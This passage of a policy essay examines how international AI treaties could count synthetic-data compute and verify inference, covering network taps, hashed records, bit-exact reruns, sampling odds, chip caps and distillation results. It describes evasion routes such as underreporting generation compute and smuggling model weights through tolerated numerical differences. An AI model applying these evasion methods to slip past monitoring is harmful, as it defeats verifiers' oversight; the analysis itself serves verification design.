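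A fair rule, though, would count only the customer conversations that go into training. Unused conversations differ from discarded samples because the company would have answered those customers anyway. If 500 billion tokens of customer logs replaced the purpose-made corpus in the example, the total would be 1.4 × 10²³, still over the limit. The burden would fall on companies with many customers, but their billing logs already hold most of the figures.

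The teacher's own training is the largest item and the one with the strongest case for exclusion. In the example it took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, thirty times the limit. If it counted, a developer that trained a student on a single page of the teacher's text would be in breach. In effect, this would ban training on the outputs of any strong model. Universities and small companies would be hit hardest, since they often learn from models that others have built. Counting only a share of the teacher's training doesn't work well either because, as Erben and colleagues note, it is difficult to establish how much of that training shows up in the quality of the data.

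Excluding the compute that originally trained the teacher is also more consistent, because a cap on further training already ignores the compute that originally trained the student. The drawback is that a page of text counts the same whether it came from an excellent teacher or a mediocre one of the same size. If negotiators wanted to address that, New York's abandoned clause is probably a better model than adding the teacher's training compute to the total. Students of designated teachers could face a lower limit.

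### When the operator has reason to leave things out

All of this depends on records that the developer keeps, which a domestic regulator has ways of getting. Under the Commerce Department's proposal in the Federal Register, companies would have had 30 days to answer the government's questions and 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. The underlying statute also lets the government inspect books and premises and take sworn testimony. A treaty's inspectors, by contrast, face an operator whose own government may want the stronger model and may not punish the operator for withholding records.

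The developer in the example could also easily underreport the compute that made its data. It could claim to have generated the text with a model with 9 billion active parameters and to have kept every token. The declared total would then be 9.9 × 10²² FLOP, just inside the limit. Inspectors could read all 500 billion tokens and find nothing that clearly contradicted the claim.

Supporters can reply that counting generation compute at least makes it a violation to leave it out of a declaration. Logs of a large teacher writing 2 trillion tokens would then prove that the declaration was false, whereas under an agreement that limits only training they would show a permitted activity. An invoice for chip time or a message from an engineer could also prove the violation, so to hide it the developer would have to keep everyone who ran the teacher or the filter quiet for as long as the agreement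 lasts. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and closer investigation of any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Both measures would be more useful under a rule that made undeclared generation a violation.

This is a good reply where the developer is a large company and its government broadly wants to comply. It is much weaker where the government has ordered the omission, since an engineer who reports it risks prosecution at home. The rule could also favour cheats, because an honest developer would stop at 170 billion tokens while a dishonest one trained on all 500 billion. To prevent that, inspectors would need evidence, independent of the operator, of what the teacher model wrote, which means checking declared inference as it happens.

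## The case for recording and rechecking what permitted models produce

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 would supply that evidence. Companies would keep running approved models for customers, but each data centre's operator would have to record what its chips did. A verifier would then rerun a random sample of the work to check the record.

Regulators have hardly tried recording and rechecking what permitted models produce. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of governing inference and notes that existing compute thresholds impose no duties on it. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already use, but Ansari rates none of them adequate against an operator backed by a capable state.

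*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the verifier's job into four checks: that declared outputs came from the declared model, that declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Most of the engineering described below concerns false declarations and undeclared work at known sites.

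### From a prompt to a verdict

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, gives the fullest description of such a scheme. It assumes the worst case, in which each government works closely with its own companies and has first-rate hackers. Suppose the hotel-booking request arrives at a data centre under this scheme.

A model must already be on an approved list before it can answer a request. Under one of the paper's example rules, the operator needs approval for every model it runs, including those used only by its own staff, and a model might qualify by passing a standard set of safety tests. Covering internal use matters because developers often use their own models to make training data.

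The chips sit in sealed groups of perhaps a few hundred, and only monitored cables connect a group to the outside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), a report from Oxford, calls this kind of boundary a digital perimeter. Guards and sensors watch for other ways out, such as radio signals. The customer's prompt comes in and the forty lines of code go out through the monitored cables.

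A network tap on the cable computes a cryptographic hash of each slice of traffic. A hash is a short string that anyone with the data can calculate, but nobody can recover the data from it. Changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different hash. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap has leaked nothing else. Taps are a familiar technology. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp its network traffic.

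The operator keeps the readable data and writes a manifest, a list that matches ranges of hashes to the work they came from. One range might cover the answer to the hotel request and the next a file download.

Weeks or years later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre. The facility contains at least three small computer clusters. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party supplies the third. Each cluster confirms that the data matches the recorded hashes, reruns the model on the prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer. The chips that do the rerun never receive the recorded answer, so a tampered chip can't copy it. The clusters also check that the model is on the approved list and that the work isn't of a prohibited kind. If all the clusters agree,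 a very short verdict leaves the facility, and the verifier never reads the customer's code.

An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a lie, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If a state can pass off failed checks as malfunctions, they deter it less, but a verifier that treats every bug as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya does not specify a procedure for resolving such disputes.

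### How few checks the verifier needs

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cankaya gives these values:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
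| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so three thousand checks work as well for a huge data centre as for a small one. This assumes that a check always exposes a false record. It also assumes that the cheating state wants to stay in the agreement, since sampling won't deter a state that doesn't mind being discovered.

### Getting exactly the same answer twice

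Rerunning a computation proves little unless an honest computation gives the same result when rerun, and on AI chips it often seems not to. The chips round each number they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 1,000. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. The order can change with the number of requests the chip handles at once. This can slightly change the scores the model gives possible next tokens, which occasionally changes the token it chooses.

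If the verifier accepts outputs that only nearly match its own recomputation, the operator can hide information in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, the operator of a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

The differences are mostly predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models on two common inference programs and got bit-identical results whenever the chip type, the software, the weights' number format, the division of work between chips and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size changes during normal service, so the operator has to log only one extra number per forward pass. An earlier method, which forced the chips to add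 in a fixed order, reduced their throughput by about 20 per cent.

The exceptions came from certain routines for models whose weights had been compressed to integers. In these routines, parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The same 8-billion-parameter model gave matching results when rerun with one routine and different results when rerun with another, so an agreement could probably just require the first routine.

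Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every bit of the results from several types of Nvidia chip. A verifier could therefore recheck work without owning or trusting the operator's chips. The program is a slow prototype, and its one complete forward pass was through a model with only 4 billion parameters.

A more distant option is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the operator prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data. In one test that Cankaya cites, proving a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one A100 chip. By the 2 × N × T rule, the pass itself would take that chip well under a second. Since the verifier needs only a few thousand checks, even this slow method might eventually be practical.

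### Looking for work that left no record

An operator could keep honest records of its customer service and use the same chips for something else, so the verifier also compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. If a group of chips could have written a billion tokens in an hour and the operator declares 600 million, the operator has to explain the difference. Often the reason is low customer demand at night. The batch sizes logged for the reruns help because they show how busy the chips were. Power readings can add evidence, though *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that these readings alone limit hidden work only loosely.

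The verifier can also fill a machine's spare memory with random data and then demand random pieces of it at short notice, which leaves no room for an undeclared model. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole group of chips and hours for the group's solid-state drives.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combined several of these methods in Plan A, its 2026 proposal for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Operators would run only approved weights and inference software. Engineers would remove the fast network between racks of chips and cap the remaining traffic at a rate fast enough for text but too slow for ordinary training. Operators would periodically wipe the racks' memory and reload approved models, while verifiers tapped the traffic and reran samples.

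Plan A aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two sides would still have to trust each other's opening declarations, the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the rules for classifying work. He also points out that many of the essential systems don't exist yet by the project's own assessment, which is true of the whole field. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot with taps and reruns on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Cankaya wants a full system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

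### Limiting the size of each computation

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a check that requires the operator to reveal much less. They call a workload compartmentalized if it splits into separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of arithmetic. Serving customers naturally has this property, since even a million-token prompt is only a few megabytes.

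A training run on a trillion tokens takes in a million times as much text as a million-token prompt, and all of it affects the same final weights. A developer could try to split the run into small steps, but each step has to start from the weights the previous one produced. For a trillion-parameter model, those weights take up a terabyte or more, hundreds of thousands of times too large for an input limit of a few megabytes. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their check during a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to get past it.

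Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a related design without the reruns. Chips are divided into groups of limited size, a device throttles the traffic to each group, and a router sends each request to a random group. Nobody has to analyse or store the traffic, but there is also no record of what the models wrote.

Neither design makes it harder to generate training data. A ten-thousand-token solution to a mathematics problem involves a short prompt, a modest amount of arithmetic and a short answer. A million such solutions can be generated as separate computations, each within the limits.

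### What a perfect check leaves open

Even if every cable has a tap, every rerun matches bit for bit and all chip time is accounted for, the verifier in the hotel-booking case learns only that an approved model gave those forty lines in reply to that prompt. The record doesn't show whether a script will later copy the exchange into a training file. Likewise, the developer who kept 1.6 million correct solutions could declare the whole job truthfully, and every sampled record would pass.

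Reading the outputs more closely doesn't reveal whether they are meant for training. Cankaya's design allows for inspector agents, language models that read the sampled records inside the sealed facility and judge what the work was for. In one protocol of this kind, the inspector may answer only true, false, unsure or error, which limits how much it can leak. An inspector agent could probably recognise help with a fraud, because the harm is visible in the text, but a worked algebra problem reads the same whether a student asked for it or a developer plans to train on it.

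Cankaya and colleagues expressly leave regulators to decide which work to allow, so this gap is in the rules rather than the taps. The records would also be very useful to an agreement that counts generation compute. If the hashes committed a developer to records of a 50-billion-parameter model writing two trillion tokens, the developer could no longer say that a small model had written its training data. Another example rule in the working paper would have developers commit to their training data as well. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists training data provenance among the things verifiers can check now or in the near future.

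Inspectors could then compare a training file with the recorded outputs inside the sealed facility. Matching hashes wouldn't be enough, because the script that built the file removed the customer's name and cut the text in different places, so the clusters would have to search the readable text. That should work for copied passages and less well for rewritten ones, but only after a developer declares a training run. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* acknowledges that inference verification is weak against monitored generation combined with a little unmonitored training.

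To restrict training data before that point, an agreement would need rules about the outputs themselves.

### Reporting how much each model writes

Operators could report the number of tokens each model produced, broken down by customer and purpose, but the totals alone would reveal little. In their worst case, Cankaya and colleagues assume 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, or about 35 trillion tokens a day in total. That is nearly as many as Qwen3-8B was trained on. These chips could produce the two trillion tokens in the earlier worked example in less than an hour and a half, and those tokens would make up about 0.2 per cent of a month's output. Even a thousand such chips would need less than twelve days, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on the use of thousands of chips for several months.

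A breakdown by customer would show much more, since few ordinary customers order two trillion tokens in a month. The report would be most informative if it also reliably stated what the tokens were for, but the operator can enter a false purpose.

The sealed facility could confirm the report's model and token counts from sampled records. If the firm rents its chips, the cloud company could check the reported total. *Governing Through the Cloud* explains that a cloud company can usually tell from non-confidential information whether a job is training or inference and how much compute it used. The compute used for inference limits how many tokens the firm could have processed. For example, a model with 50 billion active parameters can process at most about 10 trillion tokens, including prompts, with 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm that owns its chips has no cloud company to check its total, and a domestic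 cloud company would not be an independent check if the government were helping its companies cheat.

Confirming who the customers are would require identity checks like those used by banks. Ansari notes that such checks suit a few large customers with long training jobs better than many small automated requests. The engineers who ordered the work are the most likely to know its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes interviews and whistleblower programmes among its six layers of verification. These may be more useful than the taps for establishing purpose, though a good liar could mislead an interviewer.

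A list of customers and volumes would reveal significant trade secrets, because a rival could see which companies depend on the firm and how fast it is growing. A sudden rise in use by a drug company or a ministry could also reveal that customer's project. The sealed facility could reduce the damage by releasing only an alarm when an account passes a threshold and withholding the name until both sides agree to investigate. A developer could still stay below the threshold by spreading the work over many accounts, so the clusters would have to detect accounts under common control.

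### Limiting a firm's use of its own models

A developer that wants a training corpus will most likely have its own staff generate it. An agreement could therefore cap the tokens a firm generates for itself each month, or require approval for large internal jobs. According to Ansari, the EU's AI Act already covers models in internal use, with only narrow exceptions, but regulators have yet to work out what this means for inference.

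Such a limit would reveal how much the firm generates for itself and, if combined with an approval rule, the firm's stated reason for doing so. The verifier also would not have to prove intent, because a large internal job without approval would be a violation even if nobody ever trained on the results.

Customers would give up almost no privacy, but the firm would expose its most sensitive material, because internal prompts contain unreleased code and research plans. Here too, the sealed facility could release only a count. Lost work may be the larger drawback, because AI companies use their own models for programming and research, and safety testing also requires a large number of generated answers. An exemption for safety testing would be reasonable, but a dishonest operator could label other jobs as safety testing.

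The taps can count tokens, but the operator decides which accounts to label as internal. A subsidiary or a friendly company could therefore order the corpus as a customer and hand it back. Financial auditors might notice, since two trillion tokens at market price would appear in the books as a large payment, and a missing payment would also be suspicious. The limit also wouldn't cover the hotel-booking code, which the company generated for a real customer. The agreement would have to separately forbid training on stored customer exchanges, and inspectors could find a breach only by examining training files.

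### Keeping or deleting the outputs

If companies had to delete outputs soon after delivering them, they would have less to train on later. But the rechecking scheme from Cankaya and colleagues requires the operator to keep everything the tap has hashed for as long as the agreement demands, because a hash is useless without the data it was computed from. The agreement would thus oblige every operator to build a complete archive of what its models had written, which is the material a developer would want when it resumed training.

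Exact reruns would let the operator avoid this by keeping the prompts and settings, deleting the answers, and having the sealed facility regenerate any answer the verifier asks for. To regenerate the whole corpus for training, the operator would need as much compute as the first time, and the traffic would pass through the taps again. Another option is an encrypted archive that needs a key from each side to open, but the verifier could then block legitimate uses by withholding its key.

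Long retention harms privacy even if only the prompts are kept, since they contain medical questions and company code. It would also go far beyond existing practice. Until May 2026, US federal agencies at the highest of four logging levels had to keep complete copies of their network traffic for 72 hours, whereas an AI agreement might need records for years. Short retention protects customers better, but it gives the verifier less time to recheck old records with better software. Cankaya considers this rechecking one of the scheme's main strengths.

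Inspectors can easily check that an operator still has a record by asking for it, but checking that the operator has deleted something is much harder. Filling a machine's memory with random data shows that the machine no longer holds the old outputs. But it has already sent them out over the network, and the operator may have saved them on an ordinary disk in another building. The customer also has a copy and may be willing to sell it.

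## The case for limiting capacity or companies instead of following the data

None of the rules on outputs would stop a determined company from saving generated text and training on it later. If inspectors can't follow the text, an agreement could instead limit the chips and companies that produce it, or the finished models trained on it. There are far fewer of these than there are files, and the large ones are hard to hide.

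### Fewer chips

In *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper, Barnett of MIRI judges that governments could track new production of AI chips considerably more easily than they could find chips already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains that production is concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need.

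Article VI of the draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. It would also let the Executive Council cap the world's annual output of AI chips, with room to replace old ones and modestly expand approved uses. The cap is meant to prevent a state from building enough capacity for a quick exit from the agreement. MIRI also considered banning new chips or destroying existing ones, but thought that monitoring could work and that the extra safety wasn't clearly worth losing the chips' benefits.

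A cap on chips limits total inference, so a company would have to take chips away from its customers to generate a training corpus, but it would need very few. At the 2,000 tokens per chip per second that Cankaya and colleagues assumed as a worst case, 32 chips could generate the two trillion tokens in the earlier worked example in a year. At a tenth of that speed, it would take 320 chips. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so a cap that removed 99 per cent of them would still leave hundreds of times as many as the slower estimate requires.

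Heavy filtering takes more chips. A developer that kept one token in a thousand and wanted 500 billion tokens after filtering would need about 7,900 chips for a year at the faster speed, which is still about 0.04 per cent of the world's stock. A capacity cap low enough to make a training corpus hard to generate would therefore end most AI services first.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes compute caps that limit the hardware an actor may own from those that limit the operations it may perform in a given period. A cap on operations has an advantage here because it counts every operation, whether it trains a model, serves a customer or writes a corpus, so nobody has to establish its purpose. But a company that uses its whole allowance to serve paying customers can still train on the logs.

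Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of a running model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By the rule of thumb that generation takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 50 billion active parameters could write two trillion tokens in about 33 minutes without exceeding the speed cap. That cap may well restrain a very large, fast system, but it hardly limits the production of text.

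*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a way to enforce such caps in hardware. Secure processors would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it, and pass both to the next processor. A receipt could in principle accompany generated text too, but anyone can copy the text without the receipt. The paper also notes that a developer could evade a cap on individual chips by splitting a large job into small ones. Splitting a training run takes some engineering, but generating a corpus already involves millions of small jobs.

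### Switching chips off

Article VII of the MIRI draft contains a harsher rule. If the Coalition Technical Body decides that its methods can't provide enough assurance that hardware isn't doing prohibited work, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. Without working chips, nobody can generate data or train on it, so even an existing corpus is useless while the shutdown lasts.

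The rule applies only to "prohibited" activity, and the draft doesn't prohibit generating data, so an inspector who suspects a company of building a training corpus has no grounds to use it. If negotiators added that prohibition, inspectors would have to switch off nearly every chip capable of running a good model, because no current method can show that an honest record of customer service won't later become training data. The rule makes more sense as a response to an operator that refuses other checks.

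Barnett treats switching chips off as a last resort because it destroys the economic benefit of running existing models. The harm from a shutdown is probably growing, because AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026).

Switches built into the chips would act faster than inspectors. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small circuits across a chip stop it from working unless they receive a fresh cryptographic licence. Ansari expects the hardware to take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Many states would also refuse to let others disable their chips remotely, and this objection may be harder to overcome. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a mutual version, in which the signatories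 hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key.

### Weaker teachers

An agreement could also limit which models anyone may run, so that only weak models are available to generate training data. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal but regulated, and both thresholds would fall as methods improved. The MIRI draft sets the same upper limit for new training runs but allows older models to stay in use.

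Unlike a cap on chips, this rule would reduce the quality of the data as well as the amount. It would also restrict ordinary users much more than the MIRI draft would, because they would lose all the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A higher threshold would spare more services but also leave better models available to generate training data.

A rule that only approved models may run would also be hard to enforce against models that people have already downloaded. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte. A state could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett therefore regards the rule as a fallback if someone has already trained a dangerous model, and warns that it would require monitoring even small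 clusters. Banning a model also wouldn't remove the text it has already written.

A milder rule would limit who can use the strongest models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access, on the grounds that existing frameworks barely address who downstream may obtain a given capability. Tiers could keep outsiders from copying a strong teacher model, but they would do little to restrict its developer, which has the most use for the training data and already has access.

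### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that lawmakers should stop using single models or training runs to decide whom to regulate. One of their reasons is that lawmakers writing any rule on training compute would have to answer a list of questions, starting with whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Other questions concern failed runs, models that keep learning after deployment, and new designs discovered by an AI. They think lawmakers could answer all of these, but not clearly enough to keep up with the technology, and that companies would exploit differences between states' answers.

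Their sample law instead covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Such a developer might have to report regularly on major new capabilities and, between reports, disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whatever the company called it.

The disclosure rule would close one of the gaps in a pure training limit. A covered company would have to disclose even the run on 1.6 million stored solutions, which falls just below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, if it expected the run to produce a substantial improvement. The rule would also restrict almost no permitted use, since it would apply to perhaps five to ten American firms and not to their customers.

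But a spending threshold only determines which companies are covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those companies must do, and their examples range from disclosure to constant inspection like that at nuclear power plants. To limit generated data, an agreement would have to add a rule, such as a ban on training on stored outputs without approval. Inspectors based at the company could then question staff and read internal plans as well as count FLOP.

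A small supplier could still make the data while staying far below the $1 billion threshold. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, a thousand H100s would cost about $31 million and could generate two trillion tokens in under twelve days. A related worry is that a developer might divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply by pointing to laws that treat firms under common control as one. That works for a subsidiary but not for an independent seller, although a large purchase would appear in the covered company's books.

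A treaty partner would also have to trust the regulator. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. A rival government would have little reason to rely on an industry body without inspectors of its own.

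### Testing the finished model

An advantage of a capability test is that it doesn't require knowing where the training data came from. If a hidden corpus made a model much better at designing weapons or doing AI research, a good test would reveal the improvement. Customers could keep using every model that passed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have safety frameworks in which certain capabilities trigger stronger controls.

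The MIRI draft limits compute because nobody can measure capability in advance, but it also makes some use of tests. Inspectors can ask for copies of the model during monitored training runs, and the Coalition Technical Body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. These tests might reveal an unusually good corpus, but only in a declared run above 10²² FLOP.

Tests have several weaknesses as a replacement for compute limits. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's dangerous properties are hardest to establish during training, and that a rule triggered by such properties would reward developers for not looking for them. Epoch AI notes that the same model can do far more with good tools and a larger inference budget, so a test without them may understate what its owner can do with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds based on risk evaluations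 promising but says they have practical problems.

A developer can also keep running a model internally after it fails a test. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models, on criteria it hasn't specified. Blocking a release protects the public from direct misuse, but a model too capable to release may be the best source of training data the company has ever had. An agreement would have to restrict internal use of failed models as well, and enforcing that would involve all the difficulties of monitoring inference.

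### Preparing for stronger models instead

Some critics would put much less weight on controlling AI development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI seriously as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of its effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that go beyond aligning models and preventing their spread. They argue that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central."

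Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They want to reform institutions so that society can use AI well. In medicine, for example, they would ask how regulators could make drug trials faster and more efficient, rather than only observe that trials are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the background to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

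On this view, a hidden corpus matters less because society has to prepare for stronger models whether they come from stored data, better algorithms or a foreign laboratory. Preparation does not require inspecting outputs or restricting permitted uses. But it also does nothing about the corpus or the model trained on it, so it works only if the defences are good enough and arrive in time. Pendleton and colleagues, who also want more resilience, warn that AI is being adopted in American infrastructure faster than the ability to guard against its risks is growing.

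MIRI replies that some technologies favour the attacker so heavily that defence may be infeasible, and gives biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have capable AI before defenders have secured every system. This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone, though resilience would still be useful if an agreement failed.

Other sceptics doubt that anyone could enforce limits on development. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks that governments can feasibly regulate AI use within their own borders, but that a verification problem sets frontier development apart from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Ansari cites a more sweeping objection from Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require total control of computing infrastructure. Ansari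 concedes that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if developers learn to train frontier models across many small sites.

### Why compute keeps its defenders

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the standard reply that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that regulators can quantify it early, and that outsiders can verify it. The paper calls compute an imperfect proxy, best suited to an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* agrees that regulators shouldn't use compute alone, but says it may be the most attractive measure of what a developer puts in, because others are hard to compare between companies. Epoch AI criticizes FLOP totals but expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that use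 the most compute.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a practical case for compute thresholds, arguing that they burden industry little because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does one or two a year. Governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that signatories can relax a compute limit in steps as conditions improve, until it no longer restricts anyone.

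These are good reasons to keep a limit on training and to enforce it through chips, but they apply poorly to generated data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track large-scale pre-training because it needed huge and growing quantities of scarce chips and energy, and because scaling laws roughly predicted the result. Generating a corpus may take only a few dozen chips running for a year, and no comparable law predicts how much more capable the corpus will make the next model.

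## How much a student model gains from a teacher's outputs

Researchers have found narrower laws for cases where a weaker model learns from an existing strong one. Developers have also published enough recipes, with token counts, model sizes and test scores, to estimate how much compute it took to generate the text and how much the student gained. The recipes with the most complete figures date from early 2025, so their models are weak by current standards, but the same calculations still apply.

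### When distillation beats ordinary training

The most detailed study of the costs comes from a team mostly at Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, not from finished text. The team measured each model's loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, and fitted this formula:

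Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / d₁L₀)^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/Nₛ^α + B/Dₛ^β)^γ

Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ is the teacher's. Nₛ is the student's number of parameters and Dₛ is the number of tokens it learns from. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach if it trained on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the results.

The student's loss is therefore the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying. The last bracket shrinks the penalty when the student is larger or trains on more tokens. The middle factors increase it as the teacher gets better relative to what the student could have learned alone. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the penalty, and past a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affect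 the student only through the teacher's loss.

With the rules of thumb from earlier, the compute comes to:

Total FLOP ≈ 6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

The terms are, in order, the student's training, the teacher's work in producing probabilities for the student's text, and the teacher's own training on Dₜ tokens. Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer has to spend compute on all three to get a single student, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists or will have other uses, the third term can be left out. Distillation then gives the better model up to a compute budget that rises with the student's size. Beyond that budget, ordinary training does just as well.

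If a treaty permits existing models, developers can use them as teachers without paying to train them again. If a company trains a student on answers it has already sold to customers, generating those answers costs nothing extra either. A cap on training compute also keeps students' training budgets small, and distillation works best with small budgets.

The law doesn't apply exactly to a stored corpus of finished text. The general pattern probably holds, but the published recipes are better evidence of how much a student model gains from text.

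### Reasoning traces

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-documented recipe. R1 is a reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek had a partly trained version attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct answers, which gave about 600,000 examples. It added about 200,000 on subjects such as writing and translation, partly from an older dataset. The final set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek then trained six existing open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on this set for two to three passes each, without reinforcement learning afterwards.

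On AIME 2024, a thirty-question American school mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 per cent and R1 scored 79.8. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the standard chat version of the student's starting model, scored 26.7. The student therefore closed about 86 per cent of the gap between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it closed only 58 per cent.

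DeepSeek also tried to teach the same 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone. After more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts in each, it scored 47.0 on AIME. If those attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is more than the distilled model took, including its data. This comparison leaves out the 142,000 chip-hours DeepSeek used to make R1 good at reasoning. Creating the dataset took only 5,000 chip-hours.

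Some students have gained a lot from far less data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed questions that two smaller models could already answer, then picked 1,000 across fifty subject areas, favouring long traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised its AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. Forcing the model to think longer before answering added another 6.7 points, but that gain came from extra inference, not the data. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1 per cent on AIME after training on 817 examples.

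The selection mattered a great deal. Training on a random 1,000 traces from the same collection gave a score of 36.7, and training on 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7, no better than the starting model. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours instead of 7 and gave 53.3, which is one question better than the selected 1,000 and means little on a test of thirty questions.

Muennighoff and colleagues also list two models of the same size, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B, each trained on 17,000 open examples. Sky-T1 learned from QwQ-32B-Preview and scored 43.3 on AIME, where its teacher scores 50.0. Bespoke-32B learned from R1 and scored 63.3. Most of the twenty-point difference probably comes from the better teacher, although the two teams may have chosen their questions differently.

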